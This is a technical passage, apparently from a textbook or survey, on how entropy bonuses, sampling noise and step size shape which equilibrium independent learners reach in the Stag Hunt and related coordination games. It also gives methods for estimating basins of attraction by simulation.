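Starting policies and learning rates determine which basin a pair of learners begins in, but the Stag Hunt keeps both basins as long as each player follows the gradient of its own expected reward alone. Adding an entropy bonus, which is standard in policy-gradient training, can remove one of them.

The entropy of a policy measures how random it is. For a hunter who chooses stag with probability x, the entropy is −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 1/2. The bonus adds τ times the entropy to the agent's expected reward. Designers use it to stop agents from settling on one action before they have tried the others enough.

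The derivative of the entropy with respect to x is −ln(x/(1 − x)), which is minus the logit. Player 1's drive towards stag therefore changes from 3y − 2 to

3y − 2 − τ·ln(x/(1 − x)).

The new term pulls the policy towards an even mix, in proportion to the logit. The speed factor f still multiplies the whole expression. The drive now depends on x as well as y, so the variables no longer separate and H(x) − H(y) is no longer constant.

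Under softmax policy gradient, the entropy bonus only partly fixes the slow learning of nearly certain policies, because f shrinks faster than the logit grows. With τ = 0.2, a learner with a stag logit of 10 whose partner always hunts hare needs about 5,800 time units to reach an even mix of stag and hare, compared with 11,000 without the bonus.

### The new resting points

Learners stop moving when the drive is zero for both players. For player 1 this means

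x = 1/(1 + e^(−(3y − 2)/τ)),

and the same holds for player 2 with x and y exchanged. A pair of policies that satisfies both conditions is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. As τ shrinks to zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as τ grows without limit, they approach the even mix.

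In the Stag Hunt, every quantal response equilibrium with equal weights is symmetric. Suppose x were larger than y. Player 1's logit would then be the larger one, so 3y − 2 would have to exceed 3x − 2, which contradicts x > y. The resting points are therefore the solutions of

3x − 2 = τ·ln(x/(1 − x)).

No solution lies between 1/2 and 2/3, because the left side is negative there and the right side is positive. Below 1/2 there is exactly one solution for every positive τ, which is the hare equilibrium shifted by the entropy bonus. Above 2/3 there are two when τ is small, a saddle and a stag-like point. The last column gives the limits on stag's basin share when starting policies are spread evenly over the square. These limits hold for every speed factor, by the same argument as without a bonus but with the saddle in place of the threshold.

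| Weight τ | Hare-like point | Saddle | Stag-like point | Payoff each at the stag-like point | Stag's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 5.00 | 11.1% to 55.6% |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.694 | 0.9999 | 5.00 | 9.4% to 51.8% |
| 0.2 | below 0.0001 | 0.735 | 0.993 | 4.96 | 7.0% to 46.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.938 | 4.64 | 3.4% to 33.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | none | none | none | 0% |
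| 1 | 0.196 | none | none | none | 0% |

The bonus shrinks the stag basin because it pulls both players toward the even mix, which lies on the hare side of the threshold. For example, players who start at x = 0.9, y = 0.4 reach stag under the replicator dynamics without a bonus. In a numerical solution with τ = 0.2, player 1's probability of stag drops below the saddle before player 2's rises above it, and the pair ends at hare.

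### The stag equilibrium vanishes

As τ rises, the saddle and the stag-like point move towards each other. They meet when the two sides of the resting-point equation are tangent, so that their slopes are equal as well as their values:

3 = τ/(x(1 − x)), or τ = 3x(1 − x).

Substituting τ = 3x(1 − x) into the equation gives 3x − 2 = 3x(1 − x)·ln(x/(1 − x)), so x ≈ 0.878 and τ ≈ 0.321. Above that weight, only the hare-like point remains, and it attracts every start.

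A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of resting points at a critical parameter value. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a saddle merges with a stable point. Here the outcome changes abruptly. Just below the critical weight, the stag basin still covers at least 1.5% of the square, and the players in it earn 4.31 each. Just above that weight, their stag probability falls to 0.2% and they earn 2.00 each.

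Lowering τ again does not bring the pair back to stag. The hare-like point exists at every positive weight, and its probability of stag never rises above one half, so as τ falls the pair follows it down to hare. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. A common training schedule starts with a large bonus and reduces it to zero. If the weight stays above 0.321 for long enough, every pair ends at hare, even if both players started out strongly committed to stag.

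The higher bonus may have to stay in place for a very long time. Suppose a softmax pair has settled at a stag probability of 0.938 with τ = 0.3, and the designer then raises τ to 0.331. No resting point remains near 0.88, but the pair still moves very slowly there. It needs about 460 time units to fall below two thirds, or 46,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. If the designer removes the bonus before then, the pair returns to stag.

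The critical weight scales with the payoffs. Multiplying all of them by ten raises it from 0.321 to 3.21, and in the previous section's Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, it is only 0.064. The critical weight also falls as stag becomes riskier. If the advantage of stag is 3(y − p*), the critical weight is 0.75 for p* = 1/2, 0.435 for 3/5, 0.321 for 2/3 and 0.209 for 3/4.

The same mechanism helps when the better equilibrium is also the safer one. In Corrado and Hanna's game, where the better action has an advantage of 8y − 2, the worse equilibrium disappears at an entropy weight of τ ≈ 0.56. For softmax learners with evenly spread starts, beginning training above that weight and slowly reducing it to zero raises the share of runs that reach the better equilibrium from 79.6% to 100%.

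### Exploration in Q-learning

Agents that learn action values instead of policies have the same problem. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff, and under Boltzmann exploration it chooses actions through a softmax of those estimates divided by a temperature τ. Let d be the difference between player 1's estimates for stag and hare. The player's logit is d/τ, and on average d moves towards the true advantage, 3y − 2, at a rate set by the learning rate α. So

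dθ₁/dt = (α/τ)(3y − 2 − τθ₁),

which is natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus, apart from the time scale. This assumes that the agent updates all its estimates equally often. A plain Q-learner updates only the action it took, and has to divide each update by how often it plays that action to get the same flow.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, classified the resting points of this flow. There can be one, two or three, but above a critical exploration rate there is only one, and it attracts every starting point. Exploration also makes the flow shrink areas in logit space, at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. This rules out cycles, because the flow would have to preserve the area inside a cycle. When the two players explore at different rates, even a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have extra resting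 points over some range of temperatures.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied how exploration affects the players' payoffs. An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned. In any game, this regret stays below a constant if entropy counts as part of the reward. In potential games, the learners converge to quantal response equilibria, because the potential plus each player's entropy, weighted by its exploration rate, never falls. In the Stag Hunt, that function is Φ plus τ times the sum of the two players' entropies.

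Their main theorem shows that temporary exploration can divide or multiply every player's final payoff by any number M, however large, depending on the game. The game in which it divides the payoff gives each player 2M if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare, and it gives 2M − 1 to a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. At M = 2.5 it is the running Stag Hunt, where the payoff falls from 5 to 2. Increasing M raises the payoff of the joint hunt but leaves the advantage of stag at 3y − 2, so the learners move as before and lose more. The game in which exploration multiplies the payoff has its threshold at 1/3, and exploration moves a pair from an equilibrium that pays 2 to one that pays 2M. The proof describes the stag basin in the first game as the square where both players' probabilities of hunting stag exceed 2/3. The basin is larger, but the proof only needs it to have positive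 area.

The stag basin can disappear even when only one player has an entropy bonus. Suppose player 2 has no bonus and always hunts stag. Player 1 then settles at a logit of 1/τ, which is above the threshold's logit of ln 2 only while τ is below 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44. Beyond that, player 1 hunts stag too rarely for stag to remain player 2's better reply, and both players move to the hare side. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) studies coordination games in which the players have different temperatures and finds that one player's critical temperature, given the other's, generally has no closed formula.

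Battle of the Sexes behaves differently because its two equilibria mirror each other. When both players have the same entropy weight τ, there is a single resting point once τ exceeds about 0.729. Near that weight, player 1, who prefers A, chooses A about 58% of the time, and player 2, who prefers B, chooses A about 42% of the time. Each earns about 0.73, less than the 1 each would get at its less preferred equilibrium. When τ falls back below the threshold, this point becomes a saddle, and the players can move from it toward either equilibrium. In simulations by Leonardos and Piliouras, the same exploration schedule for one agent led to different equilibria depending on the other agent's schedule.

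They also ran a game with ten actions per player, starting near each of the 100 action pairs. When both agents raised and then lowered their exploration rates, every run ended at the best outcome, which has a potential of 10. When agent 2 explored less, every run ended at an outcome with a potential of 9.561, even those that started near the best one. Under both schedules, the final outcome depended on how much the agents explored and not on where they started.

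### How much exploration makes the outcome unique

For large games, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, estimated the critical exploration rate from statistics of the payoffs. They drew payoff tables at random and varied the correlation between players' payoffs. Then they used a method from statistical physics to find the rate above which Q-learning has one resting point, in the limit of many actions. With p players, and p large, the rate approaches

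(1 + c)·√(e(p − 1)),

where e ≈ 2.718 and c is the correlation between two players' payoffs, and where the rate is on a scale adjusted for the number of actions. Players with identical payoffs (c = 1) therefore need about twice as much exploration as players in a zero-sum game, for which c is close to zero when there are many players.

The simulations used two players with 50 actions each, three with 12 and five with 4. For each setting, they ran 40 generated games from 100 random starts each. The theory roughly matches the results but overestimates the critical rate, especially when payoffs are nearly uncorrelated. Even above the critical rate, it predicts that a small fraction of actions, usually under 1%, have probabilities that shrink faster than one over the number of actions as that number grows.

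Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable choice because it is the smallest rate that guarantees a unique outcome and so avoids bad equilibria. They leave open which rate is best. The suggestion fails in the Stag Hunt, where the unique outcome is near the worse of the two pure equilibria.

A more general theorem covers multi-round cooperative tasks in which agents share one reward and each sees only part of the situation. If each agent has a separate softmax policy for every history it can observe, there is a finite entropy weight above which the policy gradient flow converges to the same joint policy from every start. The proof begins with an infinite weight, where rewards do not matter and the uniform policy is the only resting point. Adding a small amount of reward shifts this point slightly, but the point still attracts everything in some neighbourhood. Outside the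 neighbourhood, the entropy's pull on large logits is stronger than any push from the rewards, so every trajectory eventually enters it.

Players in the Stag Hunt do not share a reward, but independent learners move exactly as they would if both received Φ. The theorem therefore applies, and the threshold is exactly 0.321. The theorem covers noiseless flows, but convergence under noisy updates of finite size is still a conjecture.

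The form of the bonus matters in tasks with several rounds. The theorem requires a bonus that rewards randomness only in the current decision. Another common form also rewards the current action for randomness in later decisions. If one way of matching led to an extra round with ten meaningless actions, this second form would give agents a reason to coordinate on it for the extra entropy, and a larger bonus weight would strengthen that reason.

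### Compatible partners

A unique outcome can help when agents from separate training runs have to work together, but it doesn't help in a game that gives both players 1 for matching on either of two actions. Without an entropy bonus, learners in this game match agents from other runs only half the time, as in Battle of the Sexes. Above the critical bonus weight of 1/2, both players mix evenly, so they do equally well with agents from any run but still match only half the time.

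Richer games have actions that do not depend on an arbitrary convention. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In the following runs, each player learned by independent PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and always chose its most probable action after training. Each setting used four random seeds, or five with five players. The higher entropy bonus weight was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

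| Players | Weight 0.01, same run | Weight 0.01, different runs | Higher weight, same run | Higher weight, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a low weight on the entropy bonus, four agents from four different runs score almost nothing together, although each plays nearly perfectly with the partners it trained with. Raising the weight lowers the score with training partners by a quarter of a point and raises the score with agents from other runs by almost 24 points. In the two-player game, agents from different runs scored 24.45 together, beating the previous best of 24.30, which came from a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

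Other settings also affect compatibility. PPO can rely more or less on a learned estimate of future reward, and errors in that estimate can push agents towards arbitrary conventions. In two-player Hanabi with an entropy weight of 0.05, agents that relied heavily on the estimate scored 24.43 with partners from the same run and 7.94 with partners from other runs. Agents that did not rely on it at all scored 14.96 in both cases. Networks without memory needed much higher entropy weights than networks with memory before their runs became compatible.

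In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver food in a shared kitchen, scores between agents from different runs kept improving in some layouts up to an entropy weight of 0.50, fifty times the low weight in the Hanabi runs. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game, the gap between scores with familiar partners and with strangers closed only at weights so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

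An agent that coordinates well with other runs of the same algorithm may not coordinate well with other partners. Human Hanabi players reacted badly to an agent with a state-of-the-art score when paired with other runs, and preferred a teammate that had not been optimised for that score.

### What the unique outcome can cost

In shared-reward games with two actions and equal payoffs for the two ways of failing to match, a large bonus favours the better equilibrium, because it is also the risk-dominant one. With three actions, this can fail. Suppose both players get 3 for matching on the first action, 3 for matching on the second, 2 for matching on the third and 0 for not matching. Strangers do best by always choosing the third, since they cannot know which of the first two the other has learned. But a learner with a large bonus faces a partner who mixes nearly evenly, so the first two actions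 have about the same expected payoff, which is higher than the third's. If each player then picks one of those two at random, they earn 1.5 on average instead of 2.

Communication can fail in the same way. Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for a reward of +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off with no penalty, or show Bob the pet at a penalty of 3. Either player can instead quit for a reward of 1. They can use the light with either of two opposite conventions, each earning 10, but partners from different runs may use opposite conventions and earn −10. Showing the pet earns 7 with any partner.

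With entropy weights between 8.1 and 8.5, independent learners find this solution, provided that they drop the randomness after training. If the penalty for showing the pet is 8 instead, the solution still earns 2, more than quitting, but no weight leads the learners to it. At low weights they settle on a light convention. At weights high enough to prevent that, Bob guesses too randomly for showing the pet to be worth the penalty, so Alice quits.

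## Estimating basins by simulation when learning is noisy

The boundary between basins can't be calculated exactly when the learners have an entropy bonus, and usually can't be when the game has extra states or the learners use neural networks or sampled play. In these cases, the basins can be estimated by running the learners from many starting policies and counting how many runs end at each outcome. Most errors in such a count come from choices the experimenter makes before the first run.

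### A procedure

1. Fix the distribution of starting policies and report it with the result. In the Stag Hunt, the spread of the starting logits alone can move the stag share of softmax learners anywhere from 0% to 50%.
2. Run the learners with exact gradients first. In the Stag Hunt this means updating player 1's logit by αx(1 − x)(3y − 2), computed from the payoff table, instead of by a reward from sampled play. Each start then has a single outcome.
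3. Choose the rule for labelling a run before looking at results. With exact gradients and small steps, a Stag Hunt run is decided as soon as both probabilities are on the same side of 2/3. Where no such rule exists, label a run by how close it gets to an equilibrium, and check that the conclusion survives a different cut-off. Shcherbinin and colleagues moved theirs from 0.78 to 0.86 in steps of 0.02, and their comparison between methods held at every value.
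4. Stop after a fixed number of updates and report undecided runs as a separate category.
5. Repeat the same starts with half the learning rate and twice as many updates. If the labels change, the steps were too large for the count to describe the flow.
6. Count, and give an interval with the share.

Many runs can remain undecided, with one player on each side of the threshold. When softmax learners with a learning rate of 0.01 start from normally distributed logits with a standard deviation of 5, more than a tenth of runs are still undecided after 2,000 updates, and about 1% are after 100,000. Roughly half of these will eventually reach stag, so counting them all as hare understates the stag share. It is safer to report a range, counting the undecided runs as hare at the lower end and as stag at the upper end.

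### How many runs

If n random starts produce a share p̂ at stag, the Wilson interval contains every true share p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, where the standard error is the one p itself implies. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

(p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)  and  z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

For 27 successes in 100 runs, the Wilson interval has a centre of 27.9% and a half-width of 8.6 points, so it runs from 19.3% to 36.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), does almost as well here but fails when the estimated proportion is near zero. If none of 100 runs reaches stag, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

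If about 30% of runs reach a given equilibrium, estimating that share to within ±2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.02)² × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 2,000 runs. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so ±1 point takes about 8,000.

These formulas apply to random starts. On an evenly spaced grid, the error comes from the cells that the separatrix crosses. In the Stag Hunt, the separatrix falls steadily from one corner of the square to the opposite corner, so it crosses at most 41 of the 441 cells in a 21 × 21 grid. The error is therefore at most 9.3 percentage points, and it is typically much smaller because errors in different cells mostly cancel.

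Comparing two learning rules takes far fewer runs if both start from the same policies. Softmax reaches stag from 29.8% of evenly spread starts and the replicator from 26.4%. With separate random starts, each rule needs about 2,700 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With shared starts, the test uses only the starts from which the two rules reach different equilibria. These make up 3.4% of the square, and all of them go to stag under softmax and to hare under the replicator. About 230 shared starts give an 80% chance of at least six such cases, and six out of six in the same direction is significant at the 5% level.

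Experimenters who vary the random seed do the same by giving each method the same list of seeds. Shcherbinin and colleagues compared ordinary policy gradient with an update that anticipates the partner's learning on 100 paired seeds. They reported a separate interval for each method, 19.3% to 36.4% for ordinary policy gradient and 32.8% to 51.8% for the other update. The intervals overlap slightly, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is. When they compared the methods from each starting point on the grid, 72 points changed from hare to stag and none changed the other way.

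### Finding the boundary directly

With only two probabilities, locating the separatrix takes less computation than sampling the area on either side of it. Bisection can locate it using only forward runs. It starts with a line segment that has one end in each basin, runs the learners from the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends lie in different basins, and repeats. For softmax learners with the initial x fixed at 0.9, the segment extends from y = 0 to y = 2/3. The run from its midpoint, 0.333, converges to stag, and the run from the next midpoint, 0.167, converges to hare. After ten runs the boundary is known to lie between 0.2617 and 0.2624, and its exact value is 0.2620.

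Runs that start near the boundary are slow but practical. A softmax pair moves away from the saddle at an exponential rate of 4/27, so halving its starting distance from the boundary adds about 4.7 units of time, or 470 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. Ten bisection runs at each of 100 evenly spaced values of x, or 1,000 runs in total, measure the stag share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Random starts would need about 800,000 runs for the same precision.

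Tracing the separatrix backwards in time from the saddle takes even less computation when the equations of the flow are known, and it also works with an entropy bonus. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the trace can start at (0.736, 0.734), next to the saddle at (0.735, 0.735), and the other half of the boundary is its mirror image. Bisection works on any line that crosses the boundary once and needs no equations, so it also suits learners that the experimenter can only run forwards.

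Neither method scales well to policies with many parameters. With d free parameters, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so a single curve or a few lines show very little of it.

### Basin stability

The error in a basin share estimated from random runs depends on the number of runs but not on the number of parameters. Researchers who study power grids, coupled oscillators and the climate use the same method to estimate what they call basin stability, which Menck, Heitzig, Marwan and Kurths introduced in *Nature Physics* in 2013. *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015), a review of synchronisation research, describes it as the likelihood that a system keeps a desirable state after even a large perturbation. It is the integral of χ(s)ρ(s) over all states s, where χ is 1 in the basin and 0 outside, and ρ is the density of the perturbations. To estimate it, one draws M states from ρ,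 counts the S that return, and computes S/M. Basin stability equals the basin share when ρ is the distribution of starting points.

The review considers perturbing one node of a network at a time while the other nodes stay at the synchronised state. The same test can be applied to agents that have already learned to cooperate. Suppose both hunters have settled on stag with probability 0.99, and then player 1's stag probability changes to a random value between 0 and 1, perhaps because player 1 was retrained on another task. The pair returns to stag in 65.7% of cases under direct ascent, 89.5% under the replicator and 97.8% under softmax. If the pair had instead settled on hare, with a stag probability of 0.01, it would return there in at least 99.5% of cases under all three rules, so a change in one player's policy would almost never lead to cooperation.

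The review recommends basin stability even where basin boundaries are fractal. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), which applies the measure to climate tipping points, however, warns about basins with very irregular shapes. Rounding errors can change which basin an individual start near such a boundary is assigned to, even if the overall proportion of starts in each basin is about right.

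Ordinary basin stability does not account for how long a system takes to return. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) generalises the measure to depend on the path back, and applies a version that depends on return time to a model of the Earth's carbon cycle. For learners with a limited training budget, the analogous quantity is the share of starts that reach stag within a given number of updates. Under softmax, this can be well below the basin share, because players who start with near-deterministic policies favouring different actions learn very slowly.

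### Certified regions are lower bounds

A certified region is a set of starting points, usually a ball around an equilibrium, that provably all lead to that equilibrium. Its area is only a lower bound on the basin's area. Under direct ascent, for example, the certified quarter-disc around stag covers 17.5% of the square, while the basin covers 22.2%.

The guarantee also depends on which parameters the learners adjust. Giannou and colleagues prove it for direct gradient ascent on the action probabilities and leave softmax policies in general stochastic games as an open question.

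The proof does not carry over by a change of variables, because a pure equilibrium lies at infinite logits under softmax. The policy that always hunts stag has θ = ∞, so no ball of finite radius in logit space can be centred on it. Shcherbinin and colleagues define their certified regions as balls in the space of policy parameters, but their Stag Hunt agents learn logits, so the definition does not apply to either pure equilibrium of that game. They also restate the convergence result as if convergence were certain from any start in the ball, whereas Giannou and colleagues prove only that it occurs with probability as close to one as desired. These problems do not affect the 27% share that Shcherbinin and colleagues report, because they measured it by running the learners.

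Other certificates do work under softmax. With exact gradients, one such certificate is the region where both probabilities exceed 2/3, though it covers only 11.1% of the square, while the basin covers 29.8%. Hirota's log-ratio test also avoids infinite logits and extends to updates of finite size. Exponential weights, the discrete-time form of the replicator, converges from every point of the region the test certifies when the step size is small enough. The extension assumes that players observe exact payoffs for all their actions, so it does not cover agents that see only the reward of the action they took.

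### What sampled play changes

An agent that learns from a finite batch of play sometimes updates in the wrong direction, and a few such updates can move a pair of agents across the separatrix. The starting point then determines only the probability of reaching each equilibrium.

Russell and colleagues model this by replacing the random updates with a diffusion, a smooth drift plus continuous random noise. The drift equals the mean of the REINFORCE update and the noise has the same variance. For a learner with one logit per action, the probability x of cooperating follows

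dx = [2αx²(1 − x)²ΔG + 2x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)Σ] dt + 2x(1 − x)√Σ dW,

where ΔG is the advantage of cooperating over an episode, Σ is the variance of the update to one logit, and dW is the random increment. The first term is the noiseless softmax flow. The second pushes x towards one half, but no incentive produces it. The softmax curve is bent, so equal random shifts of a logit up and down do not cancel when converted into probabilities.

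The drift in each update is proportional to the learning rate α, and the noise variance is proportional to α². Halving α and doubling the number of updates therefore leaves the total drift unchanged and halves the total noise variance. As the learning rate falls, noise has less effect and the flow describes the outcome better.

Their own setting is a population of 1,000 agents who play a Prisoner's Dilemma and may keep or change partners. Under one rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. With two rounds per episode, cooperating gives a higher payoff on average only if b·Var − 2c is positive, where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the standard deviation has to exceed about 0.26. Agents who all start at one half have no variance, so they all end up defecting under the noiseless flow. In simulations with a high learning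 rate, the agents' cooperation probabilities spread apart by chance, and a cluster of cooperators formed and survived. The diffusion matched the simulations closely at α = 0.01 and less well at higher rates.

The same method gives the probability of each outcome in the Stag Hunt for starts near the saddle. Let S = θ₁ + θ₂ − 2 ln 2, which is zero at the saddle and positive on the stag side.

- Near the saddle, the drift multiplies S by 1 + 4α/27 at each update.
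- If agents update after every round on their raw rewards, the squared gradient estimate averages 244/81 for each player at the saddle. The product of the two players' estimates averages 116/81, because a joint stag hunt raises both logits and a joint hare hunt lowers both. The variance that one update adds to S is therefore 2α²(244 + 116)/81 = 80α²/9.
- Noise that arrives later has less time to grow. Adding up all the contributions, measured on the scale of the starting value S₀, gives a total variance of (80α²/9)/(8α/27) = 30α.

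The pair ends at stag with roughly the probability that a standard normal variable is below S₀/√(30α). When both players start at 0.7, S₀ is 0.31, and without noise the pair always reaches stag. With noise, it does so in about 96% of runs at α = 0.001 and only about 70% at α = 0.01. Averaging each update over a batch of B rounds replaces 30α with 30α/B, so at α = 0.01 a batch of 100 rounds removes nearly all the risk of missing stag from this start. Many implementations subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward. With the ideal baseline at the saddle, 10/3, the variance is 20α/3 instead of 30α, and the pair reaches stag in about 88% of runs at α = 0.01.

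When starts are spread evenly, noise changes the share of runs that reach each equilibrium only a little, because about as many runs cross the basin boundary in one direction as in the other. Noise can matter more when the starts are concentrated on one side of the boundary. Without noise, runs that start at a 50–50 mix never reach stag, and even at α = 0.01 fewer than 1% do.

Noise has much less effect after the players have settled. If player 2 keeps hunting stag and player 1 does so with probability x close to 1, player 1's logit has a drift of α(1 − x) per update and a variance of about 16α²(1 − x). The factor 1 − x cancels from their ratio, so the chance that the logit ever falls by Δ is about e^(−Δ/(8α)). A fall from x = 0.99 to the threshold requires Δ = 3.9. The chance of this is negligible at α = 0.01 but roughly one in three at α = 0.5, and a fall below the threshold gives player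 2 a reason to stop hunting stag too.

*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) finds something similar for a wider family of rules that includes exponential weights. The stability properties of the noiseless dynamics largely persist at any noise level. The noise behaves like a random walk, which a steady drift outpaces over time. Policy gradient can still escape a basin, and Giannou and colleagues say that one can rule out the resulting failure to converge only where basins fill the whole policy space except for a set of measure zero. Their example is games with a potential, such as the Stag Hunt. In these games, a run that leaves one basin lands in another, so it should still reach some equilibrium, though chance affects which.

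### When noise doubles cooperation

In the Stag Hunt calculation, noise mostly blurs the boundary between basins. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found a much larger effect of noise in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent remembers both players' last moves. Their agents learn action values and take the action with the highest estimate, except with probability ε, when they choose at random.

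Three pairs of strategies are stable in this game. In the first, both agents always defect. In the second, Grim Trigger, both cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated. In the third, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, both cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice. Only Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates robustly, because after a mistake both agents defect once and then return to cooperation.

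Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by giving agents the exact average update, as in the second step of the procedure above. From 250 random starts, at most 40–50% reached Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and only when the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1. They then had the agents play K rounds with fixed strategies before each update, so that K = 1 means learning after every round and K = ∞ gives the exact average. With K of 2,048 or 4,096, a learning rate of 0.3 and ε = 0.1, over 80% of 1,000 runs ended in cooperation, about twice the best noiseless figure. At that learning rate, more than half of the noiseless starts ended in permanent defection.

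The 80% does not measure the size of a basin, because with a constant learning rate and constant exploration, the share of runs at any equilibrium depends on when the experimenter stops. Over time, the share at Win-Stay Lose-Shift kept rising, while the shares at the two other strategy pairs rose and then fell. This suggests that some runs settled on another pair, then escaped and ended at cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that an early study by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation because its trials were too short and explored too little. Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners needed about 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, and agents that updated after every round needed about a million.

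Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that noise helps cooperation because the cooperative pair is the hardest to leave under noise. If they are right, noise helps cooperation only in games where the cooperative pair has this property. In the Stag Hunt, one player's probability of stag has to fall by 1/3 to undermine the stag equilibrium and rise by 2/3 to undermine the hare equilibrium, so constant noise would probably favour hare in the long run. Barfuss and Meylahn also did not test softmax policies, which respond gradually to changes in the estimates. Their agents switch actions abruptly when one estimate overtakes the other.

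### Steps too large for the flow

Learners with exact gradients can still reach a different equilibrium from the replicator flow if their steps are large. In the Stag Hunt, exponential weights adds α(3y − 2) to player 1's logit and α(3x − 2) to player 2's. From x = 0.9, y = 0.4, the replicator flow ends at stag, and so do the discrete updates with α = 1. With α = 5, the first update moves the pair to x = 0.14, y = 0.96, and the second to x = 0.93, y = 0.01. After the third, x is below 0.001 and y is 0.29. Both are now below the threshold of 2/3, so the pair goes to hare.

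The general condition comes from the updates near the saddle. If one logit is slightly above its saddle value and the other is equally far below, an update multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2α/3. For α above 3 this factor is less than −1, so the players swap sides at each update and the gap grows, whereas under the flow it shrinks. If both players start on the same side of the threshold, the step size doesn't change the outcome, because both logits move in the same direction.

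In games where players want to avoid each other's choice, overshooting can prevent convergence. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three discrete-time models in a two-action congestion game, where an action pays less the more of a large population chooses it. All three become the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks. A biological model of reproduction converges for every step size. A model in which people imitate better-paid neighbours can converge, lose stability or become chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Exponential weights becomes unstable wherever the equilibrium lies once the step size is large enough, and almost always chaotic. Chaos here means that, for some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often.

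That example does not transfer directly to coordination games, where the payoffs push players towards the corners instead of the middle. The choice of discrete rule still matters there. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) tracks how a small volume of starting points, measured in accumulated payoffs, changes under learning in coordination games. Exponential weights shrinks the volume. An "optimistic" variant, which gives extra weight to the latest payoffs, expands it, and nearby starts separate exponentially fast. This takes time proportional to one over the square of the step size, so it may not appear in a short run.

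*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) reports a gradual transition in another learning model. When each round's payoffs shift the policy only slightly, the discrete updates spiral into the same resting point as the continuous equations. When the shifts are larger, the updates cycle around that point, and the cycle grows with the size of the shift. Rerunning the simulation from the same starting points with half the step size would reveal either problem.

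### What seeds show about neural networks

Experimenters who train neural networks usually report results from several random seeds. A seed typically sets both the initial weights and the random actions during training, so the fraction of seeds that end at an equilibrium estimates the probability of that outcome for one network, one initialiser and one training setup. This estimate is useful to someone who plans to use the same setup, but it doesn't separate the effect of the initial weights from the effect of the random actions.

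Training each initial pair of networks twice, with different sampling seeds, can separate the effect of the initial weights from that of sampling noise. Suppose 30% of runs end at stag overall. If the initial weights determine the outcome, the two runs always agree. If the weights have no influence, the runs agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Between these values, a higher agreement rate means the outcome depends more on the initial weights.

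An average across seeds may not describe any individual run. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) reports the final probability of hunting stag for several methods over 30 runs each. For optimistic gradient descent, it is 0.60 ± 0.49 for both players. A probability with mean 0.60 can have a standard deviation of 0.49 only if nearly every run ended at 0 or 1, so about 18 runs ended at stag and 12 at hare. The Wilson interval for the stag share is then 42% to 75%. For LOLA, which anticipates its partner's next update, the two players' averages are 0.47 and 0.53. If those runs also ended at 0 or 1, at least two of them finished with one player hunting stag and the other hare, which is not an equilibrium. Counting the outcomes would reveal such runs.

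Returns can mislead in the same way. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained neural agents on an Overcooked layout that forces the cooks to cooperate, with 25 paired seeds per method. The method with the highest average return, 4.77, had a median of zero, and one seed with a return of 117 contributed 4.68 of that average. They found that ordinary independent learners reached cooperation more reliably, and they did not treat the higher average as evidence that the other method was better.

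A small number of seeds also cannot rule out a large basin. If all five seeds end at hare, the Wilson interval for the stag share still extends to 43%. More seeds narrow this interval but do not widen the range of starting policies. Networks usually start near an even mix, so a thousand Stag Hunt seeds could all end at hare even if the stag basin is large. To find out whether a cooperative basin exists, the experimenter has to start some runs away from the even mix, for example by first training the networks to imitate chosen policies and then letting them learn from reward.

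## Repeated games: basins when policies remember past play

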